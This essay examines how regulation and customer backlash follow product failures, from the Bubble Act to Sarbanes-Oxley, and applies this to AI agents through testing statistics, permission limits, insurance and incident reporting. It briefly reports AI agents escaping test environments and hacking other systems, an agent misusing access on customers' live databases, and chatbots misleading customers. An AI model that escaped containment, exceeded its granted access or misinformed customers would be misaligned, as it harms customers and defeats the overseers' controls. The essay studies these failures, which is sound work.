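After a product fails, customers may avoid the whole industry and lawmakers may pass new rules, though the rules don't always address what went wrong. Much of the research on when laws follow failures concerns financial markets, because there are three centuries of crashes and scandals to compare.

### Crashes and new laws

Banner's *What Causes New Securities Regulation?* examines share trading in England and the United States since the 1690s. It finds that crashes led to bursts of new regulation, while the telegraph and the telephone did not, even though speculators were among the earliest users of both. Parliament considered new rules six times between 1720 and 1773, each time during a fall in prices or soon after one. Prices were falling in only about a third of those years, so the timing is unlikely to be a coincidence.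 The first significant American securities law, passed in New York in 1792, followed a crash that year.

Banner argues that many people always suspect speculators of cheating or of wasting money that could go to useful work. During a boom, "too many people have been making too much money" to support restrictions. When prices fall, those people stop defending the market. Banner calls this a general trend, not a rule. One clear exception came in October 1987, when American shares had their largest one-day fall up to then and no major law followed.

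Hail, Tahoun and Wang (2018), in *Corporate Scandals and Regulation*, tested a similar idea on a much larger scale. They counted 2,244 corporate scandals and 1,081 new regulations in 26 countries between 1800 and 2015, and checked whether past scandals and regulation together predicted new regulation better than past regulation alone. Including scandals improved the prediction over the whole period, and in 14 of the 26 countries taken separately. But when they split the period up, they found the effect only between 1946 and the early 1970s. After that, scandals and regulations were both so frequent that it was hard to tell which came first.

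Regulation also predicted later scandals. Rules may have pushed misconduct into areas they didn't cover, or made previously unquestioned behaviour an offence that newspapers could report. The study can't distinguish between these explanations.

The Bubble Act, which banned companies from forming and selling shares without official permission, became law in June 1720, before the crash that it is famously said to have followed. Shares in the South Sea Company, which had taken over much of Britain's national debt, rose about eightfold that year and then collapsed in September. Coffee (2018), in *The retreat from systemic risk regulation*, mistakenly describes the Act as the work of a Parliament infuriated by the crash.

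Harris (1994), in *The Bubble Act*, found direct evidence that the South Sea Company was involved in getting the Act passed, and concluded that it was special-interest legislation for the company. Coffee mentions in a footnote that the company supported the Act to eliminate competitors, which fits badly with the idea that Parliament was punishing the company. The Act is also hard to reconcile with Banner's claim that all English securities regulation in the eighteenth century came immediately after sustained price falls.

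### Do crisis laws last?

Coffee, a law professor at Columbia, argues that legislators pass strict rules in a crisis and then weaken them once the public loses interest. He calls this the "Regulatory Sine Curve". His argument relies on the economist Mancur Olson's idea that small groups with a lot at stake organise better than large groups whose members each have little at stake.

Suppose a rule costs each of ten banks $100 million a year and saves each of 100 million households $20. The households gain $2 billion and the banks lose $1 billion, so the rule is worth having. But a bank will spend $5 million on lobbyists to get rid of it, while hardly any household will spend an afternoon defending it. Coffee (2012), in *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank*, adds that a crisis temporarily changes this, because ambitious politicians then find it worthwhile to organise the public.

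Coffee's main evidence is the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which Congress passed after the 2008 financial crisis. Regulators drafted rules to limit bankers' incentive pay but had not adopted any by 2018. The Act also put banks with at least $50 billion in assets under closer supervision, and in 2018 Congress raised that threshold to $250 billion. He thought the old threshold was probably too low and the new one might be too high. Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in March 2023, had about $209 billion in assets. In its own review, the Federal Reserve blamed the bank's managers first but also said looser rules had contributed.

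The American securities laws of 1933 and 1934 are harder for Coffee to explain, since they survived largely unchanged for about half a century. He suggests that the 1929 crash had more memorable villains and that the laws were better aimed at them. He also says the European Union was slower than the United States both to pass rules after 2008 and to loosen them, because no single party or leader controls the EU. These explanations are reasonable, but he fitted them to outcomes he already knew, and a theory that allows rules to last anywhere from two years to fifty doesn't predict much about how long a particular law will last.

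### Do they address the problem?

Romano (2005) argues in *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Making of Quack Corporate Governance* that laws passed in a crisis are badly designed from the start. Congress passed Sarbanes–Oxley in July 2002, after accounting frauds at the energy company Enron and the telecoms company WorldCom. The Act required listed companies to have a committee of only independent directors oversee their audits. It also barred auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, because a firm that earns large consulting fees might overlook a client's bad accounting.

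Romano, a law professor at Yale, collected the research on both ideas. Of 16 studies of audit committees, ten found that full independence made no difference to a company's performance or the honesty of its accounts. Of 25 studies of consulting by auditors, 19 gave no reason for a ban, and three of those linked consulting to better audits. Much of this research was available while Congress was writing the law, but legislators ignored it and took their ideas from people who had been promoting them for years. The head of the SEC had failed to get a broader ban on consulting in 2000.

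The Act was also expensive for small companies. In one survey, companies with revenue below $25 million expected to spend about 0.9 percent of it on checking their internal controls, the procedures that prevent fraud and accounting errors, compared with 0.06 percent for companies with revenue above $5 billion. Only ten small companies answered, so the exact ratio is unreliable, but later surveys also found that the burden fell more heavily on small companies.

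Romano's review is strong evidence against two provisions and weaker evidence against the whole Act. She set aside the Act's new public board for overseeing auditors, which *SOX after Ten Years* (Coates and Srinivasan, 2014) treats as one of its two central reforms. That paper reviewed more than 120 studies and found that companies' accounts seemed to have improved since 2002, though nobody had shown convincingly that the Act was the reason. It couldn't determine whether the Act's benefits exceeded its costs. "Quack" is therefore too strong a word for the Act, but its supporters haven't proved their case either.

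Coates and Srinivasan's work is also a good test of whether laws passed in response to a crisis are later weakened. More than a decade later, Sarbanes–Oxley was almost intact. The exception was section 404, which makes companies pay auditors to examine their internal controls. The new board simplified those examinations in 2007, Congress permanently exempted the smallest companies in 2010, and in 2012 it gave most newly listed companies up to five years to comply. In the SEC's survey, most companies said the 2007 changes had meaningfully affected their costs.

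So Coffee was right about the most expensive part of the Act and wrong about most of the rest. Romano's later paper, *Further Assessment of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation*, argues nearly the opposite of Coffee's view: crisis laws are hard to revise or repeal because the American system of checks and balances protects whatever is already in force. There is some support for that too, since Cunningham (2025) was still asking Congress to reconsider section 404 in June 2025, 23 years after it passed.

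### Nine cases

The table compares these laws with some from other industries. The last column is a judgement, which draws on Romano's account for the laws of 1921 and the 1930s.

| Failure | Law or other response | Years between | Did it address the cause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Sea crash, September 1720 | Bubble Act, June 1720 | The law came first | No |
| Armagh railway accident, 1889 | Regulation of Railways Act, 1889 | 0.2 | Yes |
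| Collapse of American farm prices, 1920 | Future Trading Act, 1921 | About 1 | No. It restricted speculation, but farmers were producing too much grain |
| Wall Street crash, 1929 | Securities Act, 1933, and Securities Exchange Act, 1934 | 3.6 and 4.6 | Disputed. They made companies disclose more, but bad monetary policy did most to cause the Depression |
| Enron's bankruptcy, 2001 | Sarbanes–Oxley Act, 2002 | 0.7 | Partly |
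| Unsafe toys, 2007 | Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act, 2008 | About 1 | Largely. It limited lead and required independent testing |
| Financial crisis, 2008 | Dodd-Frank Act, 2010 | 1.8 | Partly |
| Collapse of the TerraUSD stablecoin, 2022 | GENIUS Act, 2025 | 3.2 | Yes for missing reserves, no for faulty code |
| Cruise's driverless-car crash, 2023 | No new law. California suspended Cruise's permit | 0.06 | Yes, for that company |

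A list of laws passed after failures makes legislation look more likely than it is, because it leaves out most of the failures that didn't lead to a law. Neither the DAO theft nor the website outages of 1999 led to one.

How quickly a law passed predicts its success less well than whether somebody had already found the cause of the failure and tried out a remedy, as with automatic brakes on the railways. The railway Act was the fastest in the table, and it worked. Congress took more than three years over the Securities Act and held long hearings, yet Romano thinks it misread the crash. Romano treats the use of ready-made ideas as a weakness of crisis laws. Parliament also used ready-made ideas in the railway Act, but engineers had already tested them.

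It is also unfair to fault the securities laws for failing to end the Depression, because that was never their only purpose. A rule that makes companies tell investors the truth can be worthwhile even if lies didn't cause the latest crash.

### Paying for someone else's failure

Customers can react much faster than Parliament. In September 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to cheat on emissions tests. *Firms and Collective Reputation* (Bachmann, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2023) examined what happened to the other German carmakers. It compared changes in sales before and after the scandal, and used a model of how buyers choose between cars to separate reputational damage from other effects, such as former Volkswagen customers looking for a different brand.

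The Volkswagen scandal lowered the value buyers placed on other German companies' cars by $2,057 on average and cut those companies' annual sales by 34.6 percent. BMW, Mercedes-Benz and Smart each lost sales, according to INSEAD Knowledge. On Twitter, negative comments about Volkswagen rose sharply. Positive comments about the other companies became less common, but negative ones did not increase. People seem to have lost some enthusiasm for German cars without accusing the other companies of anything.

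Some of that caution may have been justified. In 2020 Daimler, which made Mercedes-Benz cars, agreed to pay about $1.5 billion to settle American claims that it too had cheated on diesel emissions tests. A buyer who knows that one company cheated has some reason to suspect others that use similar technology.

The toy industry had a similar experience in 2007, when American regulators issued 212 recalls of toys and other children's products. Freedman, Kearney and Lederman (2012), in *Product Recalls, Imperfect Information, and Spillover Effects*, studied that Christmas's sales of toys for babies and small children. In the categories where a manufacturer had a recall, its sales fell by about 30 percent compared with its other toys, according to NBER's *The Consumer Response to the 2007 Toy Recalls*. An earlier version of the study found that manufacturers with no recalls sold about 25 percent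 less than in previous years.

The 25 percent figure is less certain than the 30 percent one, because it compares different years and the American economy entered a recession that December. But it makes sense that the damage spread, since many of the recalled toys and many of the others came from factories in China, and parents couldn't test the paint themselves.

When one company's failure also hurts its competitors, companies have less incentive to be careful. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten companies sell similar products, and a failure at one costs it $30 million in lost sales and costs each of the other nine $5 million. The company responsible bears only 40 percent of the $75 million total, so it will spend too little on prevention even if it cares about its own reputation. The other nine have good reason to want rules that bind every company.

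One company's failure doesn't always damage its competitors' reputations. California let Waymo, which could point to its own safety record, expand within months of suspending Cruise. Damage may spread more easily among companies that sell AI agents, as it can among toy makers, because customers have little information to help them tell reliable products from unreliable ones. Many agents also run on models from the same few developers. If one company's agent sends customers' money to a thief, customers of another company that uses the same model would be right to worry.

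### What people think of AI

The Pew Research Center has repeatedly asked Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more excited, more concerned, or equally both. The share who were more concerned was 37 percent in late 2021 and 38 percent in December 2022. It rose to 52 percent in the summer of 2023 and was 51 percent in 2024. In 2025, 50 percent were more concerned and 10 percent were more excited.

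Nearly all of the increase in public concern came in the months after ChatGPT's release, when millions of people tried AI for the first time and newspapers wrote about it constantly. That coverage included Bing Chat's outbursts, but also predictions of mass unemployment and human extinction. Concern then stayed level while courts, journalists and customers found many more mistakes, which suggests that failures didn't drive it. But Pew's question is too broad to show what people were worried about, so failures may still have mattered to some of them.

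Questions about regulation get larger majorities. In a 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, 80 percent of Americans wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant developing AI more slowly, while 9 percent preferred speed with fewer rules. The only drawback of regulation mentioned in the question was slower development, and people might answer differently if it also mentioned higher prices or falling behind China. As Coffee would point out, a few companies that care a lot about an issue can also defeat a large majority that doesn't care very much.

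In 2026 some politicians and campaigners tried to stop the most advanced AI development. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. It would pause advanced development and outlaw both AI far more capable than people and systems with certain "precursor" traits. The libertarian magazine Reason, in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), objects that the definitions would cover existing products. The bill has not become law. In November Casar said a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, was a priority for the next Congress.

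On 12 November, nonprofits including Public Citizen sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the case relies on California's laws against unfair business practices. The nonprofits cite warnings by the companies' own leaders that AI could threaten humanity.

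Those warnings are part of how people have talked about AI during the boom. A technology powerful enough to be dangerous also sounds powerful enough to be very profitable, so the same warning can attract investors and alarm everybody else. The bill and the lawsuit are mainly about what future systems might do, so they are evidence that people react to expectations about AI, but much weaker evidence that people react to failed products.

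### Laws that came before a disaster

Several governments had already passed AI laws. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies mainly to companies that train very large models and have annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act uses the same revenue threshold (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). A similar Illinois law, SB 315, is the first in any state to require annual independent audits (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). The European Union's AI Act is much broader and has separate rules for large general-purpose models and for particular uses of AI.

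| Law | In effect | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027, with audits from 2028 | Similar to California's, plus annual independent audits |
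| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | Document and publish information about models, and assess and reduce serious risks from the largest ones |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | Originally August 2026, postponed to December 2027 or later | Test systems, keep records and provide human oversight |

These laws break Banner's pattern. Legislators passed them during a boom, before any AI disaster had occurred. California's law focuses on catastrophes that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, none of which had happened. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out, so the failures of the current boom can't have prompted it.

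Banner was writing about financial markets, though, where investors oppose restrictions because they expect to lose money from them. People who use AI at work or worry about their jobs may own no shares in AI companies. Lawmakers had also heard complaints for years that they had acted too late on social media, and could learn from that without waiting for an AI disaster.

Coffee's theory fits the American laws better. He would expect industry to get weaker rules without a crisis to stir up the public, and these laws are fairly weak. California's governor vetoed a stricter bill in 2024. New York's legislature originally passed a bill with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of severe harm. Negotiations with the governor reduced the maximum fine to $1 million and removed the ban. That fine is 0.2 percent of annual sales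 for a company with $500 million in revenue, and could easily be less than the cost of delaying a product by a week.

The EU began loosening its requirements for high-risk AI uses before they had applied to anyone, which doesn't fit Coffee's view of Europe as slow to loosen its rules. The Commission proposed delaying them in November 2025, partly because the technical standards that companies needed weren't ready. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed to postpone the requirements until December 2027 for most of these uses, and until August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. The lack of standards may be a genuine reason for the delay, but businesses had also lobbied hard for more time.

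The American laws at least avoid the main fault of the Bubble Act, which protected a large company from small rivals, because their revenue thresholds exempt small developers. They also require little that legislators would have to repeal if it proved misguided, so Romano's objection to rigid mandates applies less to them than to Sarbanes–Oxley.

### Who has to obey them?

The three state laws target companies that build the largest models. An airline, a bank or a city that deploys an agent doesn't have to publish a safety framework or report its agent's mistakes. A software company that builds an agent on someone else's model usually doesn't have to either. SB 53 would not have required Replit to separate its customers' test databases from their live ones, or New York City to have a lawyer check its chatbot's answers. Those failures were also far too small to count as critical incidents.

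The EU's rules for high-risk uses cover companies that deploy AI. A bank that uses it to decide who gets a loan, or an employer that uses it to sort job applications, will have to assign trained people to oversee the system, monitor how it performs and keep its logs. These safeguards are the ones that best match the failures of AI agents so far, but the EU has postponed them. Even when they take effect, they usually won't apply to an ordinary customer-service agent that issues refunds, because that isn't on the list of high-risk uses.

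Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to inspect general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale and fine their developers up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. On 4 December, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents escaped test environments and hacked other systems.

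If the investigations go ahead, they will be a response to real incidents, and they will have taken months instead of years because the law already existed. But the incidents happened during testing, before any customer had bought the systems. According to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026), some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption puts such testing outside the Commission's authority. It is therefore unclear whether the rules apply to harm done by an unreleased model.

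Companies that deploy agents still have to obey ordinary law. In February 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to pay about 800 Canadian dollars to a customer its chatbot had misled about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A payment that small won't make an airline test its software more carefully, and few customers would go to a tribunal over a fare. But the same principle could be expensive for a company whose agent repeats one mistake with thousands of customers, if they find out and sue.

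## What would keep agent deployment in step with reliability?

Companies could test agents more thoroughly, give them less power or expand their use in stages. Courts, insurers and customers could also make a careless release more expensive. These remedies act on different links of the chain from hype to backlash:

| Remedy | Link it acts on | Evidence so far | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Early release | Medical AI with less clinical evidence seems to have more recalls | Thousands of trials to rule out rare failures |
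| Stricter standards for unsupervised agents | Early release | Long use in aviation, none yet for agents | Delay |
| Limited permissions and undo | Failure | Replit and some crypto systems limited damage this way | Agents can do less alone |
| Expansion in stages | Early release and failure | Waymo's record on city streets | Slower growth |
| Liability and insurance | Early release | Mostly theory, with few claims so far | Premiums and lawsuits |
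| Incident reporting | Failure | Aviation | Staff time and embarrassment |
| Reliability figures in contracts | Story and money | None yet | Repeated test runs |

Only the last remedy touches the story or the money, and it affects customers, not investors.

### How many tests are enough?

An agent that passes every test may just have been lucky. If it fails at a rate *p* and the trials are independent, its chance of getting through *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5 percent when

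p ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After *n* clean trials, a company can say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. To claim less than one failure in 1,000, it needs about 3,000 clean trials, or about 4,700 if the agent fails once along the way.

Rabanser's team ran 130 airline trials per agent by repeating 26 tasks five times each. Even a perfect record would only have put an agent's failure rate below about 2.3 percent if the trials had been independent. Repeated trials of the same task are not fully independent, so the actual upper limit would have been higher.

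Checking the results can cost more than running the trials. If a person needs five minutes to check each result, 3,000 trials take 250 hours. Checking enough trials to support a claim of one failure in 100,000 would take 25,000 hours, more than twelve years of full-time work.

The result also applies only to the model that the company tested. Rabanser and colleagues raised this problem with the American government in Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026). Because developers update their models frequently, the researchers recommend retesting at regular intervals. Strictly speaking, the company has to restart its count of clean trials after each update.

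An agent that passes its tests can still fail in deployment if customers ask for things the testers never tried. Suppose 1 percent of customers make such requests, and the agent gets them wrong half the time. The agent could pass 3,000 trials and still fail one customer in 200. Attackers make this worse because they look for requests that the agent handles badly.

A company can run fewer trials by testing the agent separately from the reviewer who checks its work. After 300 clean trials, the agent's failure rate is probably below 1 percent. If the reviewer then catches all 30 planted errors, the reviewer probably misses fewer than one in ten. Together, these 330 trials suggest that fewer than one task in 1,000 ends in an uncaught failure. Confidence in that combined figure is about 90 percent, lower than for either estimate alone, because either could be wrong. The figure also assumes that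 the planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones.

Testing works best against ordinary faults, such as the illegal advice New York's chatbot gave. It is less likely to catch unusual ones, such as Balancer's rounding errors, which eleven audits missed.

### Less supervision, higher standards

Rabanser and colleagues propose that companies require an agent to reach minimum scores for consistency, robustness, predictability and safety before it leaves a pilot. An agent that handles customers' payments would need higher scores for consistency and safety than an internal research assistant.

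They would also require higher reliability when nobody reviews the agent's work before it takes effect. For unsupervised work that affects critical infrastructure or public safety, they expect agents to need a success rate between 99.9 and 99.999 percent. In March 2026 they wrote that no agent came close. By the rule of three, showing that an agent meets these rates would take between 3,000 and 300,000 trials without a failure.

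For less dangerous tasks, a business can estimate the highest failure rate it can accept from what a failure would cost. If an agent saves $4 per request and a mistake costs $200, it loses money once it fails more than 2 percent of the time. About 150 trials without a failure would support a claim that its failure rate is lower. But if the agent could also destroy a database worth $1 million, that risk alone would cancel the savings unless it happened less than once in 250,000 requests, and showing that would take about 750,000 trials without such a failure. The cost of a failure should include harm to customers, or the company will set its standard too low.

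Aviation regulators certify aircraft systems against reliability targets, but nobody has shown that similar thresholds make AI agents safer. Rabanser and colleagues warn that developers could improve their agents' reliability scores without fixing the underlying faults, and that companies could use good scores to justify premature deployment. The scores are therefore better grounds for delaying an agent's release than for approving it.

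### Smaller permissions

No company will run 750,000 trials to protect one database, but a company can block its agent from deleting anything. The worst likely mistake would then cost $200, and 150 trials would be enough.

Singapore's technology regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority, recommends this approach in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). The framework treats an agent's power to act separately from its freedom to decide how to act. A company can limit the agent's power by giving it read-only access to a database or by confining it to a sandbox, an isolated system where its actions affect nothing else. The company can limit the agent's freedom with detailed instructions or by requiring a person to approve important steps, such as payments above a set amount.

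IMDA accepts that people can't watch everything an agent does, so it recommends reserving human approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions. It also recommends checking the reviewers, for example by recording how quickly they respond and how often they overrule the agent, since someone who approves every request within two seconds is probably not reading them.

Lorica (2026), in *Something keeps showing up in AI agent deployments*, describes how several large companies limit their agents:

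- At Duke Energy, an American power company, agents coordinate simulations for planning the electricity grid. Engineers review the results and make the decisions.
- DBS, a bank based in Singapore, uses chains of 70 to 80 specialised agents to help prepare credit memos, but people are responsible for the final analysis.
- The taxi company Lyft sends customer complaints about fraud or safety to people.

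These examples show how companies divide the work, but not how many mistakes the limits prevented. Lorica also warns that most published results come from the companies themselves or their suppliers.

Limits can make an agent less useful. Nick Ung of Lyft told Lorica that agents with overly scripted instructions can't handle situations their developers didn't foresee. Lyft therefore restricts what its agents have the authority to settle, but doesn't dictate every step. Controls don't have to be expensive. MRH Trowe, an insurance broker, gave about 400 employees access to a supervised agent platform, which reportedly cost about $14 per employee in the first month.

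Making an agent's actions reversible also helps. A company can keep backups that the agent can't reach, or hold each payment for a day so that an employee can cancel it. The agent must not be able to switch these safeguards off.

Giving each agent its own login also helps, because the company can then see what the agent did and cut off its access. In 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an American government agency, began a series on this subject that includes *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026).

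### Permission that grows and expires

IMDA recommends introducing agents gradually because companies can't anticipate every risk. A company can use the rule of three to decide how quickly to expand. If an agent completes *n* tasks without failing, its failure rate is probably below 3/*n*, so the company can expect no more than about three failures in the next *n* tasks. If it gives the agent 10*n* tasks instead, it could see about 30 failures.

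A company that starts with 300 supervised tasks and doubles the total at each stage will pass 300,000 after ten stages. If each stage takes a week, the delay is ten weeks. When the agent fails, the company should stop expanding until it has found the cause and tested a fix. It should also return to the first stage when the work changes, since Waymo's good record on city streets did not carry over to freeway construction zones.

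Permission to deploy an agent could also expire. One proposal for AI medical devices is a clearance that lapses unless the maker supplies data confirming that the device works. The European Union already gives some medicines conditional approvals that must be renewed every year. For agents, permission could end after six months or whenever the developer replaces the model. This would make companies retest products that they might otherwise not test again once they were on sale.

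An expiry date is only useful if someone is willing to enforce it. No regulator enforces one for most business agents, and a manager who depends on an agent will be reluctant to switch it off just because a report is late. The company may also hide bad results if its funding depends on passing the next stage. Someone who doesn't gain from the expansion should therefore judge the data.

### Liability and insurance

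Companies would have more reason to run these tests if they had to pay for the harm their agents cause. In the release-date model, a company that bears more of the harm tests for longer. The Air Canada case established that a company can be responsible for what its chatbot tells customers. In Europe, a revised product liability law is due to apply to products sold from 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, so people harmed by a defect won't have to prove that the maker was careless. The law covers injury, damage to property and the loss of private data, but not a company's lost business records.

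Liability has little effect on a company that can't pay damages. Insurance can compensate victims and also encourage testing, if the insurer charges less for agents with better evidence of reliability. Suppose an agent handles 100,000 tasks a year and each failure causes a $200 loss. After 300 trials without a failure, a cautious insurer might allow for a failure rate of 1 percent, or $200,000 in annual claims. After 3,000, it might allow for only 0.1 percent, or $20,000. The extra 2,700 trials could save more in premiums than they cost within a year.

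Insurers have done something similar before. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in 1866, inspected the boilers it insured.

Until recently, ordinary business insurance policies didn't mention AI, so they often covered its failures by default. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) reports that this began to change in January 2026, when ISO, a company that drafts standard policies for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. The exclusions define generative AI broadly enough to include most agents built on language models.

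Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, describes the three versions of the AI exclusion. The widest excludes bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation. Another excludes only personal and advertising injury, and the third excludes injury and damage caused by a company's products or finished work. A lawyer told Jergler that more insurers were asking state regulators for permission to use these exclusions.

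These exclusions apply to general liability policies, which mostly cover physical harm. An agent that leaks data is more likely to fall under a cyber policy. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) found that cyber insurers were mostly clarifying their existing wording, not excluding AI. But many cyber policies pay out after a specific security event, such as a break-in. If an agent misuses access that its owner deliberately gave it, there may be no attacker or break-in, so the owner can't be sure of being paid.

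According to Claims Journal, Armilla, Munich Re and AXA XL sell insurance against AI problems such as false answers and poor performance. Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates* reports that some British insurers are adding AI cover to their main business policies, while American insurers concentrate on exclusions.

Other companies combine insurance with checks. Lovable, which sells a coding agent, obtained AIUC-1 certification, which comes with insurance from the Lloyd's market in London (Stan (2026), in *Lovable gets AI agent certification backed by Lloyd's insurance*). A startup called Harbor raised $10 million to monitor a company's agents, block harmful actions and insure the remaining risk, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026). Harbor would lose money if its monitoring failed, so it has a good reason to monitor well.

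Insurers find this risk hard to price because they have few past claims to learn from and many of their customers use the same models. If 1,000 customers each have a 1 percent chance of a $1 million claim in a year, and their failures are independent, the insurer can expect to pay about $10 million a year. If one faulty model causes all the failures, the average is the same, but the insurer faces a 1 percent chance of owing $1 billion at once. Lyons gives the example of a badly adjusted AI camera on a production line, which could pass thousands of defective products before anyone noticed.

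Insurance can also make companies careless, because the insurer pays for their mistakes. Making the insured company pay the first part of each loss reduces this problem. There is no good evidence yet on whether AI insurance prevents failures.

### Sharing failures and asking for figures

A single company may never see a rare fault. If an agent fails once in 10,000 tasks, a company that gives it 3,000 tasks has about a 26 percent chance of seeing a failure. A hundred such companies would see about 30 failures between them, but they would know this only if they told one another.

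Rabanser and colleagues want AI to have a reporting system like aviation's, which they credit with enormous improvements in safety. NASA runs the American system and removes names from reports, so pilots can admit mistakes without giving their regulator evidence against them. An AI version would need similar protection, because companies fear lawsuits and bad publicity.

The closest official step is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), by NIST and two American security agencies, the NSA and CISA. It recommends that developers tell affected parties, the government and the public when an agent takes a significant action that nobody instructed and that breaks its operator's controls. The advice is voluntary and mainly for organisations that train or test very capable agents, though it may also apply to those that deploy them. An agent's ordinary customer-service mistake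 would rarely meet the threshold for reporting under either this advice or the new state laws on frontier AI.

Customers can demand evidence of reliability before any law requires it. In Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), Rabanser's team asked NIST to recommend that test reports score each part of reliability separately and show how much results vary between runs. A buyer could write the same requirements into a contract, along with tests on its own tasks and advance notice of model changes. Sellers would then have to support exciting claims with figures before they were paid.

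This testing would cost more than the usual single test. The team needed more than 500 benchmark runs to assess 14 models, or about 36 per model. A large bank can insist on this much testing, but a small shop probably can't and would have to rely on a certificate or on figures the seller had already produced for someone else.

### Official guidance

Singapore published the first version of its framework for AI agents in January 2026. The government's announcement, MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), called it the world's first comprehensive guide of its kind. IMDA revised the framework in May after comments from more than 60 companies. It recommends that companies test how accurately an agent carries out tasks, whether it follows company policies and how well it uses tools. The framework is voluntary, but companies remain legally accountable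 for their agents, as Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* explains.

The United States has also chosen voluntary guidance. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* supports industry-led standards, as well as research on agents' security and identity. NIST can change its advice quickly as agents improve, which would be harder with a law. But companies can ignore voluntary advice, as the Irish railway did with automatic brakes. Guidance may have more effect if insurers and customers start to require companies to follow it.

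### The case for releasing early

The New York mayor's view that developers should deploy a technology and fix problems as they appear has a lot of merit. Steamboat crews learned from experience how to prevent explosions, and no test can cover everything customers will ask for.

Delaying deployment also hurts people, though they are harder to identify. Given Waymo's safety record, more people would probably have been hurt if regulators had demanded near-perfect proof before allowing any driverless rides. An agent that helps people claim benefits they are owed could also do good despite making some mistakes, as long as someone corrects them.

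Rules can also protect large companies from competition. If each trial costs $5 to run and check, 3,000 trials cost $15,000. That is 15 percent of revenue for a company earning $100,000 from its agent but only 0.015 percent for one earning $100 million, so the larger company might even welcome the rule. Requirements that grow with the number of tasks and the possible harm would be fairer, since a startup with 50 customers has little need to prove a failure rate of one in 100,000.

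These are strong objections to making every agent meet the same high standard before anyone can use it. They are weaker objections to starting small. The table gives the expected loss from an agent that fails once in 100 tasks, when each failure costs $10 if someone can undo it and $10,000 if nobody can:

| | Failures can be undone | Failures are permanent |
|---|---|---|
| 200 tasks | $20 | $20,000 |
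| 200,000 tasks | $20,000 | $20 million |

The first 200 tasks have an 87 percent chance of revealing the fault. A company that releases the agent to everyone at once learns little more about the fault but does a thousand times as much damage. So the need to learn from use justifies only a small, reversible release.

Small trials are much less useful for finding rare faults. If an agent fails once in 100,000 tasks, a trial of 200 tasks will almost certainly miss the fault, and the company can find it only through wide use. That is acceptable for an agent that sorts emails, because people can correct its mistakes. If the agent sends irreversible payments, the company should keep requiring a person's approval, or keep a low limit on each payment, for much longer.

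Some useful work can't be made reversible. A driverless car's collision can't be undone, and a patient may act on bad medical advice before anyone corrects it. For these uses, the fairest comparison is with the people or systems that do the work now. An agent that makes fewer serious mistakes than they do may be worth deploying even though it will sometimes cause harm, but its makers need to show this with enough evidence before they expand its use.
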